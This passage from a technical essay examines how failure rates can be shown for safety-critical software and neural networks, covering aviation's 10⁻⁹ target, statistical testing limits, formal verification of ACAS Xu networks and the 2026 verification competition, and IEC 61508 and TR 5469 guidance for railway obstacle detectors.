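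The number goes back to accident statistics. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, a trade magazine article, airliners had roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That is four accidents per ten million hours. Regulators wanted an improvement, so they allowed all the systems together less than one. The International Federation of Airworthiness supplies the last step, which is to assume that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident and to give each an equal share:

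10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The training company Sassofia (2024) starts from one serious accident per million hours instead of four. By that account, the limit for all systems together only matched what aviation had already achieved. Both accounts assume a round figure of 100 failure conditions.

The FAA has kept the values derived for Concorde but warns that they are not accident-rate goals. It also defines the target in words, as a condition that is not expected to occur during the operational life of all aircraft of the type. For a very large fleet, this definition is stricter than the numerical target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If 10,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 900 million hours, and a condition with exactly that rate has a 59% chance of occurring at least once.

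### Running the finished program

Butler and Finelli first treat the program as a black box and ask how long engineers would have to run it to measure its failure rate. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. One failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take longer still. They thought test budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies of such an expensive system.

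Airlines have far more than ten copies of the software in service. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour with 95% confidence requires 3 billion hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 30 million hours a year, so it would need 100 years with no changes to the software. The table compares this fleet with 100 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year.

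| Limit on dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours for 95% confidence | 10,000 aircraft | 100 trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (upper limit of SIL 2) | 3 million | about 5 weeks | 6 years |
| 10⁻⁷ (upper limit of SIL 3) | 30 million | 1 year | 60 years |
| 10⁻⁸ (upper limit of SIL 4) | 300 million | 10 years | 600 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (aviation's catastrophic conditions) | 3 billion | 100 years | 6,000 years |

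The level that a record can support therefore depends on the size of the fleet, and people disagree about what limit, if any, the 1993 argument sets. Jones (2025), in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, a thread on a system safety mailing list, quotes Ladkin as saying that Littlewood and Strigini ruled out statistical evidence for SIL 2 to SIL 4, except in hindsight after years or decades of use. Jones disputes that reading. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever set a fixed limit, although other authors often attribute to them a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They had calculated how much failure-free running a claim needs at a given confidence level and left readers to judge whether that much was feasible. The table supports them, since a large enough fleet could gather the hours for SIL 2 or even SIL 3 fairly quickly,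 though it would gather them in service, with people already on board.

Engineers could avoid this by testing the software in simulation, faster than real time. Butler and Finelli agree that this works for a system that seldom has to respond. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their one-in-a-billion system needs about 16 months of testing. But a flight control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so at a tenth of a second per test, the simulation runs no faster than real time. Each answer also has to be checked, which can take longer than producing it. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the main doubt was now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the person or program that judges the answers. If the oracle overlooks one failure in a thousand, a billion passes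 may include wrong answers.

### An even chance of doing as well again

The zero-failure formula gives the chance that a bad system would produce a clean record. Littlewood and Strigini also asked how likely a system with a clean record is to continue without failing. Answering this requires Bayes' rule, which revises a prior belief about the failure rate based on evidence.

Suppose an assessor knows nothing about the rate r and gives every value from zero upwards equal weight, which is called a flat prior. A system with rate r runs for t hours without failure with probability exp(−rt). After a clean record of t hours, the assessor therefore multiplies the weight on each rate by exp(−rt), which leaves little weight on high rates. To make the weights add up to one, the assessor also multiplies them by t, so the revised belief about r has the density

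t × exp(−rt).

At a known rate r, the chance of surviving another s hours would be exp(−rs). Averaging this over all the rates, from zero to infinity, gives

∫ exp(−rs) × t × exp(−rt) dr = t ÷ (t + s).

A system that has run for 300,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another 300,000 without failure, but a 97% chance of getting through the next 10,000. The record is therefore good evidence about a much shorter period than the one it covers. For a 95% chance of surviving some future period, the failure-free record has to be 19 times as long as that period.

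This applies to aviation's target as worded, which is that nobody should expect a catastrophic condition in the whole life of a fleet. If "not expect" means a 95% chance that it never happens, the assessor needs a clean record equal to 19 fleet lifetimes, but the answer is no longer needed after even one.

The result depends on the flat prior, which is more pessimistic than it looks. It gives every rate equal weight, so a rate between one and two failures an hour is initially a billion times as likely as a rate below one failure in a billion hours. Few engineers would believe that about a carefully built flight computer. A prior with more weight on very low rates improves on the even chance, but the assessor needs evidence from outside the operating record to justify it.

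### Learning from each repair

When a program fails, developers find the fault, repair it and run the program again, and the intervals between failures usually get longer. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to these intervals to estimate the failure rate after the latest repair, before anyone has tested the repaired version for long.

Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. To have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours at ten inputs a second, the program could fail on only about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵. The curve falls below that rate once developers have removed 23 faults.

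But developers can only repair a fault after they have seen it cause a failure. The model predicts that the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to cause one. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. With the model, developers can estimate the new failure rate without waiting for the next failure, but in this example that shortens the time needed by a factor of only about four. The calculation also assumes that a pattern from the first six repairs continues through the next 17, which nobody could check.

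The method suits a neural network even less, because retraining is the only way to fix one. The retrained network may do worse on images that the old one handled well, and a curve fitted to earlier versions would not show the decline.

### Several versions of one program

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by duplicating parts, and one could do the same with programs. Separate teams write three versions from the same specification, and the system acts on the majority answer. Butler and Finelli suppose that each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs and that the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, a given pair fails together once in a million million runs. There are three pairs and 3,600 runs an hour, so the voted system fails at a rate of

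3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 3,600 ≈ 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Engineers could test each version enough to support its own failure figure, since a million runs take less than two weeks. But unless the versions fail independently, a system built from all three could fail anywhere from never to about once in 100 hours.

Engineers would therefore have to show independence by testing, and Butler and Finelli explain why they cannot. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. If engineers ran the system for 100 years, they would most likely see no joint failures and might conclude that the versions were independent. They would then calculate a failure rate of 3 in ten billion hours, about 300 times too low. To avoid this error, they would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

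There is also evidence that versions often do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. These programs were much less reliable than flight software, which Butler and Finelli point out is unavoidable, because very reliable programs would fail too rarely to provide any data. Such experiments therefore cannot confirm independence for highly reliable software.

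Littlewood later worked with John Rushby on a different arrangement, in which a complex channel has a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults. The worked example in *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives about one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands, with most of that allocated to causes that make both channels fail at once.

### How aviation certifies software instead

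DO-178C sets development objectives and gives no failure rate for software that meets them. Unlike a valve, a new program has no population of similar parts from which to estimate a rate, and any error it contains is there from the day it is finished. The FAA similarly accepts that testers cannot try every state of a complex system, so it lets applicants rely on development assurance, meaning planned work to find and remove errors. It reserves its probability figures for hazards that are "statistically controllable".

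DO-178C lets an applicant use the product service history of existing software to replace part of the usual evidence, if that history demonstrates equivalent safety. The assessor must consider how well the supplier controlled versions and reported problems, how long the record is, and how closely the old use resembles the new one. The FAA accepts comparable service experience as evidence that equipment works properly, and for failure conditions it classes as major, data from similar systems may be enough. Major conditions can have a rate of up to 10⁻⁵ per hour, and a large fleet can accumulate enough operating hours to support that rate within days. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA wants a very thorough safety assessment. It also lets experience count against a design at any level, so a calculated rate of 10⁻⁹ is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can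 happen.

Littlewood and Strigini objected that DO-178B, the earlier edition, demanded a very low failure probability and then accepted an insufficient method because nobody could prove the probability. Some people called this a caricature. Others used the 1993 argument to defend the standard, saying that aviation was right not to require a demonstration of 10⁻⁹ because nobody can provide one.

The two authors reply that people still have to decide how much confidence the accepted method justifies, and that this is a question about probability even if no one writes down a number. If confidence is low, a regulator can refuse the system, accept it and state the doubt openly, or set a more modest requirement for its first years and defend that as a political choice about risk. Regulators have tended to set stricter requirements instead. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station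 in England needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand around 1990, and a later British reactor design needed 10⁻⁹. Both are far below 10⁻⁵, the lowest figure in IEC 61508.

### Whether a network has the rate at all

Lohn doubts that neural networks come close to an extremely low failure rate, even if engineers could verify one, so he sees reliability as a more immediate problem for AI than testing. By his calculation, even aviation's level D allows only about 3 errors in 100 million images, if every error counts as a failure. When he wrote in 2020, the best networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories, put the right label first a little under 90% of the time. In 2022, Google researchers reported 91.0% for a model called CoCa. That is still 9 errors in 100, about three million times the rate that level D allows.

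The gap is real, but it does not measure danger, because many classification errors are harmless. An ImageNet network chooses among a thousand labels, including many breeds of dog, and a train's detector can confuse a spaniel with a terrier without harming anyone. A dangerous failure also takes more than one bad image. Suppose the detector misses one image in 100 and a person appears in 50 images before it is too late to brake. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing all 50 would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. That figure is not credible, because the misses are not independent, just as the failures of separately written programs are not. If one person in 10,000 is dressed or positioned in a way that the network never recognises, it will miss at least one person in 10,000, however good it is with everyone else.

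The per-image error rate therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate of dangerous failures. Lohn notes that other components can catch a network's errors, and that a designer can keep the system out of conditions it handles badly, such as snow.

### The safety record of airliners

Airliners that rely on software very rarely crash because of it, but this record does not show that engineers knew the failure rate in advance. Strigini (2025) recalls in workshop slides that Littlewood was already raising this issue in the 1980s. Airbus was promoting its fly-by-wire controls, which pass the pilot's commands through computers, as having a 10⁻⁹ probability of catastrophic failure per flight, and Littlewood asked how a required failure rate had come to be presented as an achieved one. Strigini agrees that scheduled air transport has turned out to be remarkably safe.

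The record does show that the software was good, but that record became available only after the aircraft had carried passengers for years. Test flights before certification add up to a few thousand hours. By the zero-failure formula, 3,000 failure-free hours support an upper limit of one failure in 1,000 hours, a million times the target rate. Even 100 million failure-free hours in service support a limit of only 3 failures in 100 million hours, still 30 times the target. Accident records also overstate the software's reliability, because pilots and backup systems deal with many failures before they become accidents.

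A better version of the reply relies on the record of the development method rather than that of a single program. If many aircraft types with software developed under DO-178 have flown safely, the next one probably will too, and an assessor can know this before its first flight. This inference is reasonable, but nobody can say how strong it is. Littlewood and Strigini complain that in 20 years the industry had collected little hard evidence on how well its recommended practices work, and that engineers do not even record how often a property they had "proved" turns out to be false. The record also includes failures. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor and contributed to two fatal crashes within two years of the type's entry into service.

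Aviation's safety record also supports confidence only in software developed the same way. The programs behind that record had written requirements, and engineers could trace each part of the code back to them. A supplier who replaces that work with a log of a trained network's failure-free hours cannot use aviation's record as evidence that the network is safe.

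## Formal proof for neural networks and where it stops

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. A specification is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check a system against. If engineers prove that a network responds correctly to every input in the set, none of those inputs can cause a failure, however rare they are. The engineers then don't need to estimate a failure rate from operating history, so they don't need the 3 billion failure-free hours it would take to demonstrate aviation's target.

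Proof has other advantages over an operating log. Engineers can have it before the system carries any passengers. It holds for any input distribution, so a proof that covers heavy snow is equally valid in Norway and Spain. Retraining invalidates both, but a computer may be able to repeat the proof in hours or days, while the log has to start again from zero. If the property is false, the search for a proof often produces an input that violates it, and engineers can correct the mistake before it occurs in service.

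*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviews 83 papers and notes that engineers can use the formal methods in IEC 61508 both to write the specification and to prove that the system matches it. It adds that such advance checking suits networks with frozen weights. If a network continues to learn in service, engineers have to check it while it runs.

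### Bounds and cases on a two-unit network

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x1 + x2 − 1).

Each max term is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common kind of unit in image networks. A unit is active when its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. Suppose safety requires y to stay below 1.2.

Testing cannot settle this. A tester who tries a million random pairs will never see a value above 1, but infinitely many pairs remain untested.

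The simplest proof method works out the range of each unit separately. Both x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so each unit gives at most 1 and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 1.2. The first unit reaches 1 only when x2 is 0, and the second only when x2 is 1, so they cannot both reach 1 for the same input.

A better method keeps track of the inputs that the units share. For a sum z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Using this straight line in place of each unit gives

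y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x1 + x2)/2 = x1 + 1/2 ≤ 1.5.

The bound improves here because x2 cancels out. It is still above 1.2, so the last step is to split the problem by which units are active.

| First unit | Second unit | Output | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 |
| active | active | 2x1 − 1 | 1 |

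Within each case the max terms drop out, leaving a linear formula whose largest value is easy to find. Every pair of inputs belongs to one of the four cases, so y is at most 1 for every pair. The inputs x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 give exactly 1, so 1 is the lowest possible upper bound.

Two units make four cases, and n units make up to 2ⁿ. Modern verifiers therefore start with bounds that are quick to compute and split a unit only when those bounds are inconclusive. If the limit had been 1.6, the straight-line bounds would have been enough without any splitting.

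### Collision avoidance for aircraft

The best-known proofs about a realistic network concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another one. Its designers calculated its advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

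Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks it uses.

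Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had ended in failure, the zero-failure formula would support only a claim of at most 2 failures per million encounters, at 95% confidence. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead presents a program for proving properties of the networks. The program extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear constraints. It starts with values that may break the max rule at some units, repairs those units one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times.

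They tested ten properties, including these:

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | proved for all | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| Intruder close and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
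| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | false | 11 hours |

The last result was a real fault. The program found an input for which the network disagreed with the table, and the team planned to correct it by retraining. Another property was false for 35 networks, but the engineers decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The specification needed correcting instead, because they had required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst choice when the intruder is far away and slow, and had not allowed for the networks' strong tendency to repeat the previous advisory.

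With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. For the property in the first row, the program needed only 1.5 million splits across 41 networks. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds often fixed all the others.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, because one just runs the network on it. Finding one, or showing that none exists, is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their argument uses one of these problems, in which someone has to make a list of conditions such as "A or B or C" all true at once. If a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

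1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

is 1 when at least one of them is true and 0 when none is. A network can calculate this for every condition and add up the results. The total can equal the number of conditions only if it is possible to satisfy them all. A method that could verify every network quickly would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly too, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

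NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of each size and does not make any particular network impossible to verify. The ACAS Xu networks were far easier to verify than the worst case.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory. In flight, the aircraft turns, its new position changes the network's inputs, and the network issues another advisory a moment later. Engineers call this closed-loop operation. Katz and colleagues did not establish whether an aircraft that followed the advisories would avoid a collision.

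Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran took up that question in 2022, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys at once, and an intruder that flies straight, but still found encounters that ended in a collision. The earlier proofs remain correct, but the properties they covered did not guarantee collision avoidance, even in a system with five inputs and a well-understood purpose.

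Closed-loop proofs have succeeded on simpler systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that proved avoidance properties for two open-source imitations of the ACAS systems, one for horizontal turns and one for climbs and descents. It also cites a later comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance, which found that no tool both scales to larger problems and always reaches an answer. All closed-loop proofs also depend on a mathematical model of how aircraft move, and are only as good as that model.

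### Checking every point

The original table is a more complete specification than any list of properties, since one can require the network to give the same advisory as the table every time. For the two open-source systems, Christensen and colleagues meet this requirement by running the trained network on every point in the table and storing the right advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In use, the system checks for a stored correction first and uses the network only if there is none. They call the combination of network and stored corrections a Safety Net.

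| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Points checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored (calculated from the rows above) | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

A less accurate network needs more corrections but is no less safe, because the stored advisories make up for every error. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a purely table-based ACAS X needs, but the simplified systems cover far fewer situations, so the comparison makes the method look better than it is. The Safety Net returns only one advisory for each point, and a plain list with one byte per point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, which is less than either Safety Net. The networks save no memory at this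 scale, so the work is best read as a demonstration of the checking method. Christensen and colleagues also describe it as a demonstration, on a reduced version of the real task.

Checking the full ACAS Xu specification at a similar spacing would require about 1.2 billion points for each network. The horizontal system takes about 20 microseconds per answer on an ordinary processor, and at that speed checking one network would take about seven hours. Exhaustive checking is therefore realistic for a system with a few inputs and a table to compare it with.

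The guarantee covers only the points in the table. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest point, whereas the original ACAS design interpolates between neighbouring points. The horizontal system has 41 bearings for the full circle, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. Rounding can then change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which misplaces an intruder 10,000 feet away by nearly 800 feet. An earlier Safety Net avoided this problem, but only for one pair of speeds and one moment in the encounter. Its developers divided the input space into 304,000 boxes and used formal verification to check the network over each whole box. Both versions are guaranteed only to agree with the table, so they repeat any bad advisory it contains.

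### The computing cost of large inputs

Nobody can check a neural network that processes camera images on every possible input, because even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values and about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible versions.

The number of possible images is a weak argument against proof, because a proof does not have to check each image separately, just as the proof for the two-unit network did not check every pair of inputs. If each of the 150,528 values may change by one shade in either direction, there are about 10⁷¹,⁸²⁰ different images, and a verifier can calculate bounds that hold for all of them in one pass through the network.

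Large networks are hard to verify because the bounds leave many units undecided, and each undecided unit can double the number of cases. Wider sets of inputs also leave more units undecided. Katz and colleagues checked whether an ACAS Xu network gives the same advisory for all inputs within a certain distance of a chosen one. At one test point, the proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and 4 hours for a distance of 0.1.

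Levy and Perl put the practical limit for exact proofs at a few thousand neurons, meaning units, and use this as a reason to prefer statistical testing. That limit is out of date. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest in which 13 verifiers attempted the same problems on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Some of the networks were far larger than those of 2017:

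| Network's task | Weights | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small photographs, by a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 |
| Small photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Full-size photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 |

The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds like those above with case splitting, and runs both on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

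A success rate of 94% does not show that the computing problem is nearly solved, because the problems were not a random sample of what industry might want to prove. The people who propose them choose networks and properties that a verifier has some chance of settling within minutes. The vision transformers, for example, were cut to two or three layers. The 18 problems on the largest network, VGG-16, range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image, and success on the easy ones is little evidence that a verifier can settle the hard ones.

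A better measure comes from networks that their developer trained to be easy to verify. One of them sorts small photographs into ten categories and gets 83.5% of 10,000 test images right. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the network gets 66% of the images right and still does when each brightness value changes by up to 2 parts in 255. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6%. Seven-layer image networks of this type usually have more than 100,000 units, well beyond the limit that Levy and Perl give.

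Training a network for stability reduces its accuracy. When the developer trained the same type of network to withstand changes of 8 parts in 255, it classified only 57% of the unaltered images correctly, and the verifier could guarantee correct answers under such changes for 35%. Ordinary training gets more than 95% of these photographs right. For the train's detector, the loss of accuracy would outweigh the added stability, since stability does not help a person whom the network fails to detect in a clear image.

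### What nobody can write down about a pedestrian

The other obstacle is the lack of a precise specification, which faster computers would not solve. For ACAS Xu, "an intruder directly ahead" can be written as limits on a distance and two angles. The train's detector has to recognise a person on the track, and nobody can define exactly which arrays of 150,528 numbers show a person. If engineers could write that definition precisely enough for a proof, they could turn it into an ordinary program and would not need a network. Human labels don't provide the definition, because they apply only to images that somebody has looked at.

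Researchers therefore prove a different property, one they can write down. Most often they choose stability under small changes, which means the network must give an image the same label after any change that shifts each brightness value by at most a small number ε. Many of the competition's image problems take this form.

A network that answers "clear track" to every image is useless, but it would pass this test because it is perfectly stable, and a verifier could prove that instantly. Researchers exclude such cases by counting only images that the network already labels correctly. If the supplier then proves the detector correct and stable around each of 10,000 photographs of people on railway lines, each proof covers one photograph and its near-copies.

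Those near-copies differ very little from the original photographs. Suppose a person in a dark coat, with a brightness of 40, stands against a pale wall with a brightness of 200. If the person moves sideways by one pixel, the values along the edge of the coat change by 160, while the proof allows for changes of perhaps 2 or 8. A proof for one video image therefore may not cover the next image of the same person. Someone lying down or carrying a ladder may look like none of the 10,000 photographs, and the network can miss that person every time even if every proof is correct.

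Widening the allowed change, ε, does not solve the problem, because with a large enough ε the set around a photograph includes versions in which the person has faded into the background, and a good detector should change its answer for those. When ε is half the full brightness range, the set around every image contains the same uniform grey image. A network that was stable to that degree everywhere would therefore have to give every image the same label.

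Some of the competition's other problems come closer to what a railway needs. One uses a simplified object detector and requires that at least one of its boxes still marks the same object after any small change to the image. Another replaces arbitrary pixel changes with real camera movement, which is a more meaningful test, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A train travelling at 100 km/h and taking ten images a second moves 2.8 metres between images.

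The most promising idea uses a second network to draw the pictures. In one set of problems, this generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. Another network then estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the true distance. This lets developers specify a property of the scene rather than of its pixels, and having only five inputs makes the proof easier. However, the proof covers only pictures the generator can draw. If the generator never draws a person carrying a ladder, the proof doesn't cover that case, so developers have to show by other means that the drawn scenes include everything a real camera might capture. The pictures in these problems are also tiny, at most 64 by 64 pixels.

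### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

The proof for the two-unit network assumed exact arithmetic, but computers round. In single precision, a number format that many networks use, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two processors that add the same weighted inputs in different orders can therefore produce slightly different scores. An output that a verifier has proved to be at most 1 might come out as 1.0000001 on the train's computer, which would exceed a safety limit of exactly 1 despite the proof.

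Verifiers also round numbers in their calculations. Katz and colleagues estimate that exact arithmetic would have made their verifier at least ten times slower. They used rounded arithmetic instead, and their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations if the error exceeded one part in a million. They acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

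Ladner and colleagues had to change the competition's rules because of rounding. In earlier years, judges accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated limits, so one program could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly. If its output misses the target by at most 0.0001, the program that found it gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another program's proof. In borderline cases, the verdict can still depend on the software that runs the network.

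Engineers can often close this gap by leaving a margin. If the limit is 1, they prove that the exact output never exceeds 0.99 and then show that rounding cannot add 0.01. PyRAT, the verifier that came third in the competition, already accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. A margin is harder to find for a detector's image scores because some will always lie close to the threshold.

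Ordinary bugs may be a greater danger than rounding. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer on the main track. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed program gave 94. Judges can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they discover a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. To catch false proofs, the developers of some problems now hide counterexamples in them. In the longer term, the organisers want each verifier to write out its proof in a form that a separate program can check. An assessor would then have to trust only the checking program, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

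### A verifier written by AI

Vibecheck, which placed second in 2026, is largely the work of an AI system. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it over two months with Claude Code, a programming tool that runs Anthropic's language models. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the judges recorded no wrong answers. An older program from the same university group settled 1,378, though it entered only about half the benchmarks and did not use a graphics processor.

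This is good evidence that AI can make verifiers easier to build, at least for people who already know the field, as Bak does. It is weaker evidence that AI has extended what verifiers can prove. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, and its developers describe only one part, a fast search procedure, as possibly new. NP-completeness applies to every method, including any that AI devises. Better search may still settle many more of the networks that people train in practice, because those are rarely the hardest cases.

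The competition provides no evidence that AI has helped with the specification. Engineers could use a larger, more accurate network to determine which images contain people, and then try to prove that the train's detector always agrees with it. The proof would require an enormous amount of computation, and it would show only that the detector agrees with the larger network, even when the larger network fails to recognise a person.

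### Which networks proof can cover

Formal proof can be feasible for a network with a handful of measured inputs and a rule that engineers can write down. The competition includes controllers with two to six inputs, for which verifiers try to prove, over the controller's whole range, that a system in a safe state will stay in one. It also includes networks from the aerospace company Collins that estimate a part's remaining life, with rules such as that certain readings must give an estimate within a certain range. For these functions, a proof can replace operating history as evidence that the network follows its rule, and European aviation guidance already allows for such proofs. Engineers still need failure figures for the sensors and actuators. They also need a reason to believe that the rule is right, as the collisions in closed-loop ACAS Xu show.

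For image networks with up to a few million weights, verifiers can often prove stability around individual images, especially when the developers trained the network with that in mind. Engineers can use such proofs to identify a fragile network and to compare two versions of it. The computation required is still a serious barrier for much larger networks and for changes as large as those between successive video frames, though much less of one than in 2017.

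Nobody can prove that a detector of any size recognises every person on the track, because nobody can state formally what the proof would have to show. Engineers can prove properties of the simpler software around the detector, such as a monitor that limits the train's speed, but the detector itself remains unproven. An assessor also cannot convert the share of images on which the detector's output is proven stable into missed people per hour, which is the quantity a SIL limits.

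## Assurance through the development process

Makers of ordinary software achieve a SIL mainly by following development methods graded by level, without measuring how often the program fails. Supporters of this approach want to extend it to trained networks, for suppliers who can neither prove the train's obstacle detector correct nor wait for a long operating history. The supplier would control image collection, labelling, training and testing as strictly as other suppliers control designs and code. The network would receive its level before the train carried passengers, and operating experience would later confirm or contradict the assessment.

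As with a proof, the team can repeat the work soon after retraining instead of starting a new log. The work can also expose mistakes early. For example, a reviewer who notices that the training images include no people at night has found a likely cause of failure that might take years to appear in a log.

Some existing methods carry over easily to neural networks. Assessors using the CASS (2023) certification checklist look for evidence that developers record every change to the software, prevent unauthorised changes and can rebuild earlier versions. A supplier can do all this for images, labels and weights. But the assessors also check that a sample of the requirements is precise and unambiguous, and would not pass one such as "Detect any person on the track". At SIL 4, they also expect a formal specification of the safety function.

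### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

Many engineers believe that IEC 61508 rules out neural networks above SIL 1, the lowest level. In Part 3, a table of techniques for software architecture design lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" for SIL 2 to SIL 4. The table is neutral on the technique at SIL 1, as *AI at work* (2021) points out. Analog Devices' blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* takes the entry to cover any use of AI. So does *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), which adds that standards for railways, process plants and machinery are just as rigid.

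The row covers much less than that. The rows around it list ways to keep a system safe after a fault, such as repeating a failed operation or dropping less important functions. In the 2000 edition of Part 7, IEC describes the AI technique as a way to forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance, using rules that developers might derive directly from the specification. Its two references for the technique date from 1986 and 1989, and one is a textbook on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by people. A network that detects obstacles does not correct faults in the train's software, so the row does not describe it. Even when a technique is marked "not recommended", a developer may still use it after justifying it to the assessor.

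The broad reading persists partly because there are good reasons behind the row. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* lists them from another table in Part 3: the technique may make software harder to understand, predict, verify and match to its specification. These objections apply more strongly to a neural network than to an expert system, whose rules a reviewer can read. Morikawa and Matsubara connect the row with software that reconfigures itself while it runs, but they still doubt that testing a finished network can make up for the design phases its developers skip. A supplier who wins the argument about this row therefore still has to address the rest of Part 3.

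### How TR 5469 sorts technologies and uses

In January 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that offers guidance on using AI in safety functions but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to TR 5469, IEC is reviewing the row on fault correction for future editions of Part 3.

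TR 5469 first sorts AI by its role. The examples in the last column apply its levels to a train.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A detector that applies the brakes |
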